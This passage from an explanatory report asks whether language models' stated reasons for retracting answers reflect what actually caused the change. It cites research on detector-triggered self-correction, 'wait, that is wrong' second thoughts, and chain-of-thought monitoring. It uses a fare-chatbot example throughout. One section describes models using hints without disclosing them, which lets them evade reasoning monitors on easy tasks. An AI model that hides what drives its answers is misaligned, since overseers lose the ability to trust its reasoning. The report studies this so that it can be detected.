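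This complicates the question of whether the stated reason is faithful. Suppose a model takes back "Hillary Clinton" and writes that she was born in Chicago. Writing down the birthplace may well have contributed to the retraction, but the model had already given the answer a low internal rating, which made it more likely to mention her birthplace. The stated reason would then be a real step in the process, but not the first one. The models have no obvious way to report the low rating. A user doesn't need to know about it to learn whether the politician qualifies, but a programmer does need to know about it to understand why the model retracts some errors and not others.

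### Retractions set off by a detector

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used internal signals to train Gemma-3-12B-IT to correct itself. One probe marks each factual claim in the model's answers, and another estimates the probability that the model made it up. If the estimate is high enough, the system gives the model a separate prompt to maintain, retract or correct the claim. During training, two further probes graded the retractions and corrections, which was much cheaper than having a stronger model look up every claim.

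The complete system reduced false claims by 58 per cent. Of that reduction, 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims to begin with, 13 from resolving individual claims, and 35 from inserting the corrections into the answer while the model was still writing it. The inserted corrections evidently affected what the model wrote next.

The detector caught 56 per cent of the false claims that remained after training. Of those, the model corrected 22 per cent, properly retracted 36 per cent and mishandled 42 per cent. It therefore corrected or properly retracted about a third of all the remaining false claims.

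In this design, the system can log which claim the detector flagged, when, and with what probability, so the office can establish why the model reconsidered that claim and not another. But the detector does not identify what is wrong with the claim. The model writes that part of the explanation itself, and the log cannot confirm it. Suppose a fare chatbot retracts a statement about Ada's discount because the detector flagged it, and adds that the city changed the rules in March. The log would show why the chatbot retracted the statement, but someone would still have to look up the rules to check whether they changed.

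### "Wait, that is wrong"

Reasoning models often write second thoughts such as "wait, that is wrong". Many of these do not lead to a different answer, even though they look like withdrawals with a reason given. In *First Try Matters* (2025), Liwei Kang and colleagues studied what eight reasoning models wrote after first reaching a candidate answer, using five sets of mathematical problems. They found that this text mostly confirmed the answer and rarely changed it.

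When the answer does change, the second thought may not be the cause. Suppose the chatbot writes, "Ada is a resident, so she gets the discount. Wait, she holds a pass. She pays the full fare." The office can delete the middle sentence and let the model continue from there. If the model now concludes that Ada gets the discount, the second thought made the difference. If it still concludes that she pays the full fare, the sentence wasn't necessary, but it may still have influenced the original answer, because Ada's question also mentions the pass and the model could have picked it up from there once the sentence was gone.

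Scott Emmons and colleagues argue in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that written reasoning is more likely to matter when a task is too hard to do without it. A model can use a simple hint, such as a user's suggested answer, without mentioning it. When the researchers made the hints harder to use, so that the model had to work through several steps, its text revealed what it was doing. The low disclosure rates in tests with simple hints therefore do not show that reasoning text is uninformative in general. Yang and Jia also found that retraction had some benefit in mathematics. When they pushed Llama's internal signal towards "wrong" at the point where it had made a calculation mistake, it retracted the step and then reached the right answer in 20 per cent of cases.

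Ada's fare is one of the easier problems in this range. A model can work out in one step that a pass ends the discount, so it has little need to write out its reasoning, and what it does write is less likely to show how it reached the answer. Written reasoning is more likely to show this when the model works through a long diagnosis of a software fault.

Readers are poor at telling which steps in a reasoning text influenced later ones. Mosh Levy, Zohar Elyoseph and Yoav Goldberg tested this in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025). They altered reasoning texts to measure which earlier steps influenced a later one, then asked people to pick out the influential step. Participants were right 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing. A reader who sees "wait, she holds a pass" just before the answer changes will naturally assume that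 the sentence caused the change. The office can check this by deleting the sentence and running the model again, but Ada can't because she has only the text.
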